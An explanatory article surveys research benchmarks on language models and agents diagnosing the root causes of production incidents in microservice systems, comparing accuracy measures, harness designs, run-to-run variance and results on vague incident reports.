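# How reliable are language models at root cause analysis of production incidents?

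## What is root cause analysis, and which part of it is given to a language model?

Root cause analysis is the search for the fault that set off a failure. In computing, the failure is usually an incident, meaning an unplanned breakdown or slowdown of a running service that someone must respond to, such as a shop's checkout failing or a bank's app hanging. The on-call engineer, often a site reliability engineer (SRE), is the person whose turn it is to respond. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on recorded failures, divides the answer into three parts: which component failed first, when it failed, and why (an overloaded processor, for example). Companies and researchers now give some of this search to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They differ considerably in how much of the search they hand over and in what they accept as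 an answer.

Finding the root cause is hard because a large service is typically a collection of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. The OpenTelemetry Demo Store, an open-source web shop that researchers use for experiments, has about a dozen, including separate programs for the cart, payments and stock. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) puts production systems at hundreds to thousands. When a shopper adds a product to the cart, the frontend program calls cart, cart calls inventory, and a fault in any of them can disrupt the request. Xu and colleagues point out that a fault can also spread between containers (packaged programs) that share a server, even if they don't call each other.

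Many such systems run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a pool of machines and keeps them running. A pod is one running copy of a program, a node is a machine that hosts pods, and a Service (with a capital S) is a fixed address for reaching the pods that do a particular job. The address is fixed because the pods behind it can change over time, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

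Engineers monitor a running system through telemetry, the data it records about itself. OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind the demo shop, defines the three standard kinds. A metric is a measurement taken while the program runs, a log records an event, and a trace is the path of one request through the application. Kubernetes adds records, called events, of what happened to its own pods and nodes.

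| Telemetry | What it holds | Example from a web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A number tracked over time | Inventory received 1,450 requests in one minute |
| Log | A message a program wrote at a given moment | Cart wrote "Connection refused" |
| Trace | One request's route, with timings and errors | Frontend called cart, cart called inventory, the last call failed |
| Event | A Kubernetes record about a pod or node | A payment pod restarted |

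Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, collected 90 test incidents from eight public datasets, and the telemetry for a single incident ranges from 37,000 to 5.6 million rows.

### From the alert to the written review

An incident usually starts with an alert, a notice that monitoring software sends when some reading goes out of bounds. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, sets out Google's procedure and advises alerting on what customers experience, because alerts tied to a system's inner workings correspond poorly to real harm and break when the implementation changes. An alert set up this way shows where the damage appears, but the fault that caused it may be somewhere else.

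The next step is triage, in which the on-call engineer decides whether the problem is real, how bad it is and who should take it. Diagnosis and mitigation follow, and they overlap. Mitigation is any action that restores service, such as undoing the latest release or restarting a program, whether or not it removes the cause. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* lists mitigating the problem ahead of determining its root cause, which makes sense while customers are waiting. But many mitigations work only if applied to the right component, so some diagnosis has to come first. Once the service is back, the engineers write a review, or postmortem, of how the incident unfolded and what should change.

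Language models can be used at nearly every one of these steps. Crume and colleagues propose using them to automate assessing severity, analysing the root cause and suggesting mitigating actions. *TrioXpert* (2025) lists earlier model-based tools that each handled one task: summarising the incident, writing database queries, triage, locating the fault or recommending a mitigation.

The model usually starts its diagnosis right after the alert. *KRCA* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that helps analyze more than 2,000 alerts a day. The engineers responsible for the affected services later establish the true cause in a postmortem, and the company scores the model's diagnosis against it. Such a record of true causes is an answer key, which most papers call "ground truth".

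Research tests often don't require the model to detect the failure. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model is told that a failure occurred between 09:00 and 09:30 on a certain day, and has to find the component responsible and the reason it failed. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, go further and extract the alerts from the raw telemetry beforehand, so the model only has to reason about them.

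### The inventory incident

A small case, rca100-main-0104, shows why the origin can be hard to see. It belongs to RCA-100, a set of 103 incidents that Cai and colleagues released for testing. Engineers created the incidents by fault injection, which means they broke the demo shop on purpose, so they knew the cause from the start.

In this case, which Bi and colleagues examine in detail, inventory's Service selected no pods. Its address still existed, but no pod received the requests sent there, so cart's calls failed. In the logs, inventory was serving requests until 01:59:22, and cart's calls were refused from 01:59:23.

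Cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and in one cart pod the line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" went from 43 occurrences in the period before the fault to 609 during it. The errors then appeared in the frontend, where shoppers would see them. Inventory produced no errors of its own. Its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to 109 and then to none, because calls could no longer reach it. A search for the component with the most errors therefore leads to cart, and some of the methods that Bi and colleagues ran on this case identified it as the root cause.

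An engineer who already suspected the inventory service could confirm or rule it out with one command. The first check in Kubernetes' *Debug Pods* for a misbehaving Service is whether it has endpoints, meaning pods to send requests to. The hard part is knowing which service to check.

Cart's errors are a symptom, a visible effect of the fault, here in a different component from the one that broke. The Service without pods is the root cause. Google frames the distinction as two questions, what is broken and why, and then adds a complication: in a layered system one person's symptom is another person's cause. Slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who runs the database and a cause to the engineer whose website has become slow. In the same way, the frontend's engineer would be right to trace the errors on the page to cart, and would still be one step short. (Google also allows for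 several root causes in one incident, each worth repairing, though most test cases record just one.)

The propagation path is the route by which a fault spreads from the broken component to the visible symptom. It runs opposite to the calls, so if requests go from frontend to cart to inventory, a failure in inventory spreads to cart and then to frontend. Cai and colleagues label every RCA-100 case with a chain consisting of a cause, one or two steps of propagation and an impact. In their worked example, the payment service returns errors, which makes checkout fail, which makes the operation that places orders fail. The label also specifies at least 882 errors at each of these three points as evidence. Because the threshold is the same for all three, error counts alone cannot distinguish the origin from the places the fault reached, and one also needs to know which service calls which. The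 inventory case is harder still, because the origin has no errors to count.

### Three ways to use a model

In the earliest approach, the model sees no telemetry. It reads an incident report written by a person and predicts the cause, and often a mitigation as well. According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025; AIOps is the use of AI to run computer systems), language models moved the starting point of root cause analysis from automatic detection towards such human-written material. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and Dang, 2026) is a public test of this use, built from the reports of five cloud systems. A report may well contain engineers' reasoning that no metric would show, but Riddell and colleagues object that it gives the model a limited and often summarised view of the system. The inventory case supports their objection, because a report that mentioned only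 failing carts would omit the one telling fact, that inventory's requests had stopped.

A model can also read the telemetry itself in a single call. The raw data is far too big for that, so a program first selects what to include. In Bi and colleagues' version, which they call one-shot, the program includes at most 120 metrics, each of which must have moved by at least four times its normal spread and changed enough relative to its usual level. The program groups log lines that differ only in details and counts each group before and during the fault. It then adds statistics from the traces, a list of the system's components and the Kubernetes events. For the inventory incident, the selected data came to 136 items and about 75,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nothing restricts how the model reasons about this data, but it can't see anything the program left out.

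An agent, by contrast, is a language model that investigates in several steps. It issues a query or a command, reads the result and decides on the next one. The program that feeds the model data and carries out its actions is called the harness. Some harnesses are minimal. Bi and colleagues' SQL agent has tools to list the data files, read their structure, run database queries and submit an answer, with a limit of 100 calls. They also tried Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes its own analysis scripts. Other harnesses prescribe more of the investigation. Xu and colleagues split the work between a controller that plans and an executor that writes and runs code, and they instruct the controller to check metrics first, then traces, then logs. Riddell and colleagues compare an agent that decides each step as it goes with one that plans at the start and revises the plan along the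 way.

"A language model did the root cause analysis" can describe a program that read two paragraphs of prose or one that ran thirty queries over a million rows, so accuracy figures from the two are not comparable.

### What counts as a right answer

Tests also differ in what they ask for. The simplest answer is the name of a component. Bi and colleagues accept a ranked list of names and score the first five, and where the answer key names a service, they count one of its pods as a match. Xu and colleagues ask for any combination of the component, the start time and the reason. One of their labels gives the component as shippingservice-1, the start time as 09:09:06 on 20 March 2022, and the reason as container read I/O load. The model gets a point if every requested part matches, and none otherwise.

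The most demanding versions of the task also require the path the fault took through the system. Riddell and colleagues ask for a ranked list of hypotheses, each with a component, a fault type, a path and a written justification. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compares agents' paths with hand-annotated ones, and scores the services on the path separately from the links between them. For the inventory incident, an answer that names only the component would be "inventory". The three-part answer would add the time, 01:59:23, and the Service without pods. The full path would run from inventory through cart to frontend.

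Models can also write up the whole analysis as a free-text report, which the AIOps survey treats as a new task that came with language models. These reports are hard to grade. Riddell and colleagues argue that the usual method, measuring how closely the wording resembles a reference text, can hide a diagnosis that is partly wrong.

Research in this field mostly uses two measures. First-answer accuracy, written PR@1 or Acc@1, is the share of cases in which the model's top-ranked answer is a true root cause. Exact-set accuracy is the share of cases in which the model names all the true root causes and nothing else. Three invented incidents show how much the two measures can differ.

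| Answer key | Model's ranked answer | First answer right? | Exact set right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inventory | inventory | Yes | Yes |
| payment, database | payment | Yes | No, one cause is missing |
| inventory | cart, inventory | No | No, cart does not belong |

First-answer accuracy here is two out of three, or 67%, and exact-set accuracy is one out of three, or 33%. A more lenient measure, which requires at least one true cause anywhere in the answer, would give 100%. Listing extra, incorrect causes after the first answer doesn't lower a model's first-answer accuracy, but even one makes the whole case wrong under the exact-set rule.

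*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 leading models on 500 incidents. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases and recovered the exact set of correct services in 20.7%. In 61.5%, they named a correct service and also connected it to the symptom by a verified path. Fang and colleagues call a diagnosis ungrounded when the service is right but the path is missing or wrong.

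Some tests are stricter than either main measure, and others are more lenient. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) requires the full set of components and the full set of fault types to match the answer key. Cai and colleagues give partial credit for a neighbour of the true component, so in the inventory incident an answer of cart, which is one call away from the fault, could still earn points. The name of a measure can also be misleading. *NetCause* (2026), a study of faults in large networks, reports "exact match" accuracy of 35.5% (11 of 31 incidents), but it counts an incident as correct when the top-ranked hypothesis is a true root cause, which is first-answer accuracy.

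## How often do models find the fault in recorded test data?

When Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA in January 2025, the best model got the full answer in about one case in nine. The test has 335 recorded failures from three large systems (a telecom company's database, a bank and an online market), with over 68 GB of telemetry, or about 523 million lines. A model scores only if it gets every requested part of the answer (component, time, reason) right, but the prompt narrows the choice considerably by listing all the possible components and reasons.

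Xu and colleagues first put a sample of the telemetry straight into the prompt, using 53 kinds of metric that engineers had picked from 1,263 because they helped to identify these particular faults. Even with that help, no model solved more than 7.16% of the cases. The researchers then built RCA-Agent, which has a controller and an executor. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved 38 cases, or 11.34%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had done best with the sampled data but dropped to 2.69% as an agent, because it rarely fixed its own code after an error. Claude solved 16.78% of the questions that asked for one element, 9.09% of those that asked for two, and none of those that asked for all three.

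Those models are long out of date. In September 2025, the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues maintain still listed only the January 2025 entries, so newer figures have to come from separate papers, which use different models and often different portions of the 335 cases. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.6% and 43.9% with two models, and its system also solved some of the three-element questions.

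*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores so far. The tests used the last fifth of each system's cases. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.5 with no preparation for this kind of work, averaged 44.9% across the three systems. With OpsHarness, an extra layer that learns from earlier incidents, the average rose to 58.0%, with 72.7% on the telecom system, 64.2% on the bank and 37.1% on the market. The samples are small. The telecom percentages fit a test set of 11 cases, so 72.7% would be eight correct answers.

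### Fifteen methods on the same ninety cases

Bi and colleagues ran 15 methods on the same 90 cases, drawn from eight public datasets after screening out cases with faulty labels or missing evidence. Papers on diagnostic agents usually test a new agent against a few rivals on a few systems, often with data the researchers collected themselves. In Bi and colleagues' study, each method received the period of the incident, an earlier period for comparison, a list of the system's components and the telemetry, and had to return a ranked list of suspects.

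Three of the methods are the simple harnesses: one call to a model over pre-selected data (one-shot), an agent that writes database queries (the SQL agent), and Codex. Five are published agents that other researchers built for root cause analysis, and each fixes part of the investigation in advance:

- Flow-of-Action (FoA) matches the incident to a written procedure and follows its steps.
- RCAgent passes data to expert sub-agents, which analyse it for a main agent.
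- RCA-Agent is the OpenRCA design, with its controller and executor.
- DecompRCA has a program draw up a shortlist of at most 15 components, which the model then reorders.
- mABC uses several models in different roles, which follow the chain of calls down from the alert and vote.

The remaining seven use statistics or causal analysis instead of a language model. The simplest, NSigma, ranks components by how many standard deviations their metrics rose above normal.

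| Method | First-answer accuracy | Fault in a service (59 cases) | Fault in a pod (20) | Fault in a node (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 63.6% |
| SQL agent | 72.8% | 79.7% | 63.9% | 52.5% |
| One-shot | 65.3% | 72.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| FoA | 53.3% | 66.7% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| RCAgent | 49.3% | 59.3% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| RCA-Agent | 43.3% | 48.6% | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| DecompRCA | 28.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% |
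| mABC | 15.6% | 21.2% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| NSigma (best without a language model) | 38.9% | 33.9% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| RCD (worst without a language model) | 5.9% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

The language-model figures are averages over three mid-priced models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Codex and mABC each ran on only two of them. The simple harnesses scored 65–77%, the published agents 16–53% and the methods without a language model 6–39%. On each model, every simple harness beat every published agent, although one-shot's 5.9-point lead on Luna was not statistically significant.

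The simple harnesses did even better with stronger models. Codex reached 87.0% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.7% on GPT-6 Astra. The best run, Codex on Sol with higher reasoning effort, reached 88.9%. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon, so the best achievable score may be higher.

Every method that used a language model did worse when the fault was in a pod or node than when it was in a service, and the drop was largest for the published agents. When the fault was in a node, these agents mentioned that node in 85–90% of runs but mostly blamed a pod or service running on it. These percentages are rough because there were only 11 node cases.

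NSigma, by contrast, did better on pods, because a pod's own metrics show when it runs out of memory or processor time. On the 34 cases of that kind, NSigma scored 62%, close to the 65% for one-shot on Luna. On 33 cases where the evidence was in logs, traces and events (errors, outages, wrong configuration, broken network links), NSigma scored 15%, while Codex and the SQL agent on Luna reached 67%. So the language models' advantage on these cases comes mostly from reading evidence that simple statistics on metrics miss.

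Speed and price matter too when a service is down.

| Model and harness | First-answer accuracy | Time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 68.9% | 69 seconds | $0.009 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 85.6% | 574 seconds | $0.055 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, SQL agent | 85.6% | 45 seconds | $0.083 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex, higher effort | 88.9% | 277 seconds | $0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex, higher effort | 86.7% | 216 seconds | $1.32 |

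The third row is probably the most attractive for an on-call engineer, since the cheaper run with the same accuracy takes almost ten minutes. For each published agent, at least one simple harness was more accurate and cost no more, and at least one was more accurate and no slower.

### What each method read in the inventory incident

Bi and colleagues explain the result by tracing how the methods handled the inventory incident. The clues to the answer are that a line in cart's logs lists inventory as the address refusing the connection and that inventory stopped receiving requests. All the runs below used GPT-6 Luna.

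In the one-shot setup, the model's pre-selected data included the refusal line and how often it appeared before and during the fault. The model cited that line and ranked inventory first in all three runs.

The SQL agent reached that answer in 31 steps. It first listed the tables, then counted failing calls by service, which led it to cart. A search of the logs for error words found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused cart's connections. To check whether inventory was at fault, the agent queried its requests per minute and found that they had fallen to zero. After looking at inventory's own logs and its place in the system, the agent submitted inventory as its answer.

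Codex needed only seven commands. The third was a script it wrote to compare every component and metric before and during the fault. Cart's error rate ranked highest, but the same output contained the refusal line. Codex then compared the records of inventory, cart and frontend, read the logs from the two minutes around the start of the fault, and named inventory as the faulty component.

FoA never read the logs. Luna described the incident to it only as a "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure that covers metrics, requests at the entry point and traces. After one round, FoA's judge, a model that decides whether the search is over, accepted cart as the root cause. The task was harder than FoA's designers intended. In their design, the alert states the type of fault, which leads to a more suitable procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give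 away part of the answer. Luna picked the same general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases, and only four of the 12 available procedures include a step for reading logs.

mABC stopped one call short. It started from an alert at the shop's entry point a few minutes after the fault began, moved to frontend, and examined the four operations that frontend calls. In that minute only cart's operation for adding an item received a call, which failed, so mABC blamed cart. A method that follows live calls can't reach a service that has stopped receiving them. NSigma had a similar blind spot. It scores only increases, and inventory's request count had collapsed, so that metric ranked 372nd out of 373.

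The failing methods all looked at data that a program had selected in advance, and the selection left out the decisive evidence. One-shot is a partial exception because a program also selects its data, but that selection is broad, and the model can reason about it in any order.

### Does a fixed procedure do harm?

Bi and colleagues also measured how much of the investigation is fixed in every case, as the share of model calls that the program makes regardless of what the model decides. FoA's call to its judge after each procedure is an example. The share was zero for the three simple harnesses, at least 10% for mABC, 29% for RCA-Agent, 35% for RCAgent, 51% for FoA and 100% for DecompRCA, which makes only one call.

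Measuring the fixed share takes some judgement. One-shot and DecompRCA each make a single call, but One-shot's counts as free and DecompRCA's as fixed because DecompRCA's model only reorders a list. The true cause was on that list in just 57.8% of cases, which caps DecompRCA's score. Among the published agents, a larger fixed share does not go with lower accuracy. FoA has a larger fixed share than RCA-Agent and is more accurate. Bi and colleagues say that the share measures how much of an investigation is fixed, but does not prove that the fixing lowers accuracy. Showing that would require removing one agent's prescriptions and running it again.

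Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested a system of their own on OpenRCA. Their prompt told GPT-5.2 to list the anomalies, group them by time, analyse each group, select a cause with a preference for the earliest anomaly, and then review the choice. When they removed these steps and kept the data, tools and model the same, the number of cases solved in the market system rose from 11 to 22 out of 78. It also rose in the two other conditions they tried, but none of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

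They then restored the procedure and removed only the preference for the earliest anomaly, which gave a net gain of eight cases. They suggest this is because the benchmark's faults occur close together, so the first minutes of a time window often still show the previous fault. The model's estimate of the start time was typically off by 700 seconds with the preference and by 34 seconds without it.

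Huang and colleagues compared general coding agents with purpose-built ones on OpenRCA and on RCAEval, a set of faults injected into three open-source demonstration systems. They used Claude Code as the general agent for Anthropic's model and Codex for the other models.

| Model | General agent, OpenRCA | RCA-Agent, OpenRCA | General agent, RCAEval | RCA-Agent, RCAEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 1.9% |
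| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9% | 26.4% | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2% | 28.0% | 20.4% | 1.9% |

Across both tests, the general agent outperformed RCA-Agent with every model, averaging 36.1% against 17.9%. Much of that lead comes from RCAEval, though. Xu and colleagues designed RCA-Agent for OpenRCA, where it matched Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and beat Codex on DeepSeek-V4. A general agent relies on its model to plan the search, so a weaker model may still benefit from being given a plan. Bi and colleagues also allow for this possibility, since they tested only models from 2026.

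The best method also varies from one system to the next. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined the common practice of choosing a benchmark's overall winner for one's own system. Using 11 systems from three benchmark families, they concluded that pooled rankings hide which method wins on each system. In Bi and colleagues' results, for example, FoA was the most accurate method on the 12 cases from RCA-100, at 72.2% against 66.7% for Codex, although it clearly lost overall.

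### How much changes from one run to the next

A language model can give a different answer each time it sees the same incident. On Luna, three runs of Codex over the 90 cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread wide enough to reverse a comparison between two methods.

Bi and colleagues therefore ran Luna and Sol three times on each case and computed two figures. A is the share of cases the model solved in at least one run, and U is the share it solved in some runs but not all. A minus U is the share it solved every time. Four invented incidents illustrate this calculation.

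| Incident | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Counts towards A | Counts towards U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | yes | yes |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | no |

Each run here scores 50%, but the model gets only one incident in four right every time. A is 75% and U is 50%.

With Luna, the SQL agent and Codex solved about 85% of the cases in at least one of three runs (A). They solved 32–36% in some runs but not all (U), so they solved only about half in all three. With the stronger model Sol, A rose by 2 to 7 points and U fell to 7–8%. Luna could solve most of the cases that Sol solved, so Sol's main advantage was consistency. That matters a good deal to an engineer who asks once and has no answer key.

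Letting the model investigate in several steps, by contrast, helped it solve some cases that one-shot never solved, but did not make it more consistent. One-shot on Luna failed in every run on 26% of the cases, compared with 14–16% for the two agents, while its U was about as high as theirs.

Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model think longer before it answers, improved first-answer accuracy by only 2 to 4 points for the two agents on Luna or Sol, and the runs took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Switching from Luna to Sol improved accuracy by 14 to 18 points. The run records show that agents queried more components at higher effort, but this rarely changed their answer. Sol queried fewer components than Luna (12% instead of 16% with Codex) and made better use of what it found, which may explain why changing the model helped more.

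### Recorded answers to live commands

In most of these tests the recording is a set of files, but *Cloud-OpsBench* records a system's replies to diagnostic commands. Its builders break a running test system, check that the fault has taken effect, and store the output of 12 tools, which do things like list pods, read a service's logs, test a connection or show source code. Each case contains about 600 stored replies for the smaller application and 1,700 for the larger. An agent later issues commands as it would on a live system and receives the stored replies, so every agent faces the same incident but has to decide what to check.

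The collection has 754 cases with 57 types of fault in two open-source applications, the 11-service shop OnlineBoutique and the 41-service ticketing system TrainTicket. Eleven models identified both the right component and the right type of fault in an average of 59% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored highest on OnlineBoutique with 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket with 68%. Several of the models, including GPT-5, date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

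Models score far below their averages on one kind of fault. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the cases labelled easy and 89% of those labelled medium, but none of the hard ones, where the best result was 29%. In the hard cases, the injected fault slows things down, for instance by delaying or dropping network traffic. Every pod looks healthy, the logs contain no message about the fault, and many services become slow together. Easy cases often include an explicit message, such as one about a failure to download a program's image.

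*Cloud-OpsBench* also scores the evidence that an agent gathered. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting everything needed to confirm it in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases. The researchers read 100 such runs from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without checking the configuration or component that produced it. In five, the agent had confirmed the cause in a way that the scoring did not recognise.

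General coding agents led here as well, by a smaller margin. With every agent running GLM-5.1, Codex scored 86% on OnlineBoutique and 67% on TrainTicket, compared with 81% and 55% for a basic agent that decides one step at a time, and 76% and 62% for one that plans first. On OnlineBoutique, Codex used more than twice as many tokens as the basic agent.

### Agents that learn from past incidents

Engineers get better at diagnosing a system as they learn how it normally behaves, and a model seeing the system for the first time lacks that knowledge. In an example Huang and colleagues give from OpenRCA's telecom cases, an agent investigating a spike in response times blamed the host whose network-error counter had jumped the most, but that counter is always noisy under load. The true cause was a container whose processor use had risen from almost nothing, which was a small change in absolute terms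 but meaningful to anyone who knew the system.

Their OpsHarness, which runs on top of Codex or Claude Code, tries to build up such knowledge automatically. An engineer marks each diagnosis right or wrong and supplies the actual cause. OpsHarness then compares the successful investigations with the failed ones and proposes additions to its notes, such as a useful order of checks or a warning about a misleading metric. It accepts a proposal only if the new notes improve accuracy or reduce cost on the cases they came from and do no worse on a separate set of past cases. About 37% of proposals fail these tests.

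Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, OpenRCA and RCAEval, accuracy was 36.1% for the bare agent, 41.4% with OpsHarness before any learning, and 59.0% after learning. The time and tokens spent on each diagnosis hardly changed. Without the separate check, accuracy at the end of the learning period was 33%, compared with 43% for a version that never learned and 83% for the full system. These three figures come from the cases used for learning, so they are not comparable with the 59.0%. In one instance, after several network faults, the version without the check started to favour network explanations and misdiagnosed processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

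Simpler ways of using past cases have mixed results. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, giving three models examples of successful past investigations raised their average score from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but lowered it from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Gopal and Krishnan had a model write rules from an analysis of past failures on one copy of the market system, then applied the rules to a second copy. Accuracy on the second copy rose from 14.1% to 35.9%, and this gain did remain statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules that the same model wrote without seeing any incidents gave 19.2%.

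Some of this improvement may come from knowing which parts tend to break. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a worked example from another incident in OpenRCA's bank system, and found that it helped mostly when both incidents had the same faulty component. That kind of knowledge is useful to a team whose incidents repeat, but it does little for a new type of failure. Most of the cases that OpsHarness still got wrong involved a fault that was new to it.

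### Why scores near 10% and near 90% can both be true

One difference between the tests is what counts as a right answer. Bi and colleagues' 88.9% is for naming one component, while OpenRCA questions may also require the reason and the time to within a minute. Requiring more lowers the score even when the model and the incidents stay the same. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of the OnlineBoutique cases, but both the component and the type of fault in 68%. Gopal and Krishnan ran another published agent on 70 OpenRCA cases. It found the right component in eight but scored zero, because all eight questions also required something else.

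Models can also lose points for extra answers. ITBench-AA, an IT incident test described on Hugging Face, lowers a model's score if it adds a mere symptom to the correct root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%. Fang and colleagues' exact-set score of 20.7% on OpenRCA 2.0 is based on a similarly strict measure.

The evidence a model receives matters just as much. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both far stronger than any model available in early 2025, a single ready-made prompt for each OpenRCA case and no way to query the data. The models scored 10.5% and 10.6%, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as an agent.

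The errors came largely from the prompt. The program that prepared it flagged any metric that moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the few minutes before the incident. In the bank system, Java programs fill and clear their memory about every five minutes, and the flagging program marked this harmless cycle as anomalous in 97% of the periods that had no fault. As a result, the component at fault was almost always in the prompt but had the largest anomaly score in only 8% of cases. When Lee and colleagues calculated the average and standard deviation from the whole fault-free period, false alarms on that metric fell from 97% to 4%.

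Wang and colleagues also use a program to prepare the evidence, but theirs compares each metric with its behaviour over the full day, and the model can retrieve more detail with a fixed set of tools. This is the method that scored 40.6–43.9%. Bi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because someone has to describe each new system to the program by hand.

A better model helps even when nothing else changes. Gopal and Krishnan ran the original RCA-Agent with GPT-5.2. Their results for the separate systems add up to 74 of the 335 cases, or 22%, about twice the 2025 score. In Bi and colleagues' comparison, the one-shot method scored 60.4% with Luna and 82.2% with Astra.

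Hints can also raise a system's score. According to Gopal and Krishnan, RCAFlow, another system built for OpenRCA, solved between 34% and 47% of the cases in each of the benchmark's three systems when it had a file of rules for recognising the benchmark's faults. Without those rules, it solved between 10% and 16%. OpenRCA also gives every model the half hour to search and the number of failures to look for, so even its lowest scores include help that an on-call engineer may not have.

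## What changes when the incident starts as a vague complaint?

Tests on recorded data usually give the model the rough time of the failure, a list of components that could be responsible, and the knowledge that exactly one thing broke (or, in OpenRCA, how many things). A good alert also gives an on-call engineer a time and often the name of a service. An engineer who hears only that customers are having trouble with the site has far less information. The fault may have started hours earlier, several faults may overlap, or the system may be healthy and the complaint mistaken.

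A complaint that arrives ten hours late leaves 20 half-hour periods to examine instead of one. In a shop with 19 services, there are 19 possible answers if exactly one service is known to be at fault, 190 if one or two could be, and 1,159 if up to three could be. Evidence soon eliminates most of these, but overlapping faults also make it harder to find every cause. A model that finds any given fault half the time, independently of the others, will find both of two faults 25% of the time and all of three 12.5% of the time.

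### ORCA-Bench

In *ORCA-Bench* (2026), Gong, Choi and colleagues tested agents without most of this help. Traversal, which sells AI software for diagnosing incidents, produced the benchmark with researchers at Columbia University and Cornell Tech, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding that a general model is not enough.

The researchers ran a shop application of 19 microservices, written in 13 programming languages, for six days and collected more than 50 GB of telemetry. Agents search the telemetry with tools that engineers use, such as Prometheus for metrics and Jaeger for traces, and can read the application's full source code. Traversal describes the environment as live, but *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which compares incident benchmarks and introduces a new one, classes it as recorded telemetry. Agents choose where to look but do not repair anything.

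The initial reports in the 1,079 tasks range from naming the failing service to saying only that "users are reporting site issues". They arrive minutes to many hours after the fault, and the tasks involve one fault, a cascade or several overlapping faults. Expert site reliability engineers checked every entry in the answer key, and the automated scoring agreed almost perfectly with human judges.

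Of five leading models tested, the best identified every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which start from the vaguest reports, the best score was about 10%. The hardest tasks may also involve longer delays or more overlapping faults, so the wording of the reports may not explain the whole drop.

Both figures are far below the 87–89% that Bi and colleagues' best runs reached on recorded data, but their test gave the model the incident's time period and a list of components, and only its first answer had to be right. Fang and colleagues' 20.7% for identifying the exact set of services on OpenRCA 2.0 is more comparable, and it is similar to Gong and colleagues' result.

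A vague report makes it harder to choose where to start. In the inventory incident, a complaint that customers can't add products to the cart would point to the cart service, which is one call away from the faulty service. A complaint about "site issues" could lead an agent to investigate any service with an unusual reading. Gong and colleagues found that agents often settled on the most visible symptom, especially when the faulty service was several calls away from it. The weakest model proposed an implausible root cause in about 40% of its investigations.

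Taking away the source code lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, which is a large loss when the best medium-difficulty score is 25.3%. Telemetry may show that payments fail for one group of customers, while the code shows the condition that rejects them. Some of the benefit may be specific to test applications, though. The OpenTelemetry shop, for example, has built-in faults that testers turn on with named switches, so an agent that reads its code can see a list of possible faults that a company's code doesn't contain.

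Fu and colleagues count 884 tasks with an incident and 195 controls in which nothing is wrong. An agent that always names a cause would get every control wrong. *Causely* (2026) suggests that this weakness is real, though its evidence is thin because the paper promotes the commercial product it tests. The product works out causes in advance and passes them to an agent. It improved accuracy most clearly on a healthy system, where its "no active root cause" result gave the agent a concrete reason to conclude that there was no incident. Agents without the product had to infer this from raw telemetry, in which something nearly always looks odd.

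### ITBench and its 2026 version

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) released 102 scenarios in *ITBench*, covering several kinds of IT work, including site reliability. Agents built on the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios. In May 2026, IBM, which supplied the data, and Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, published ITBench-AA, a version that tests only diagnosis.

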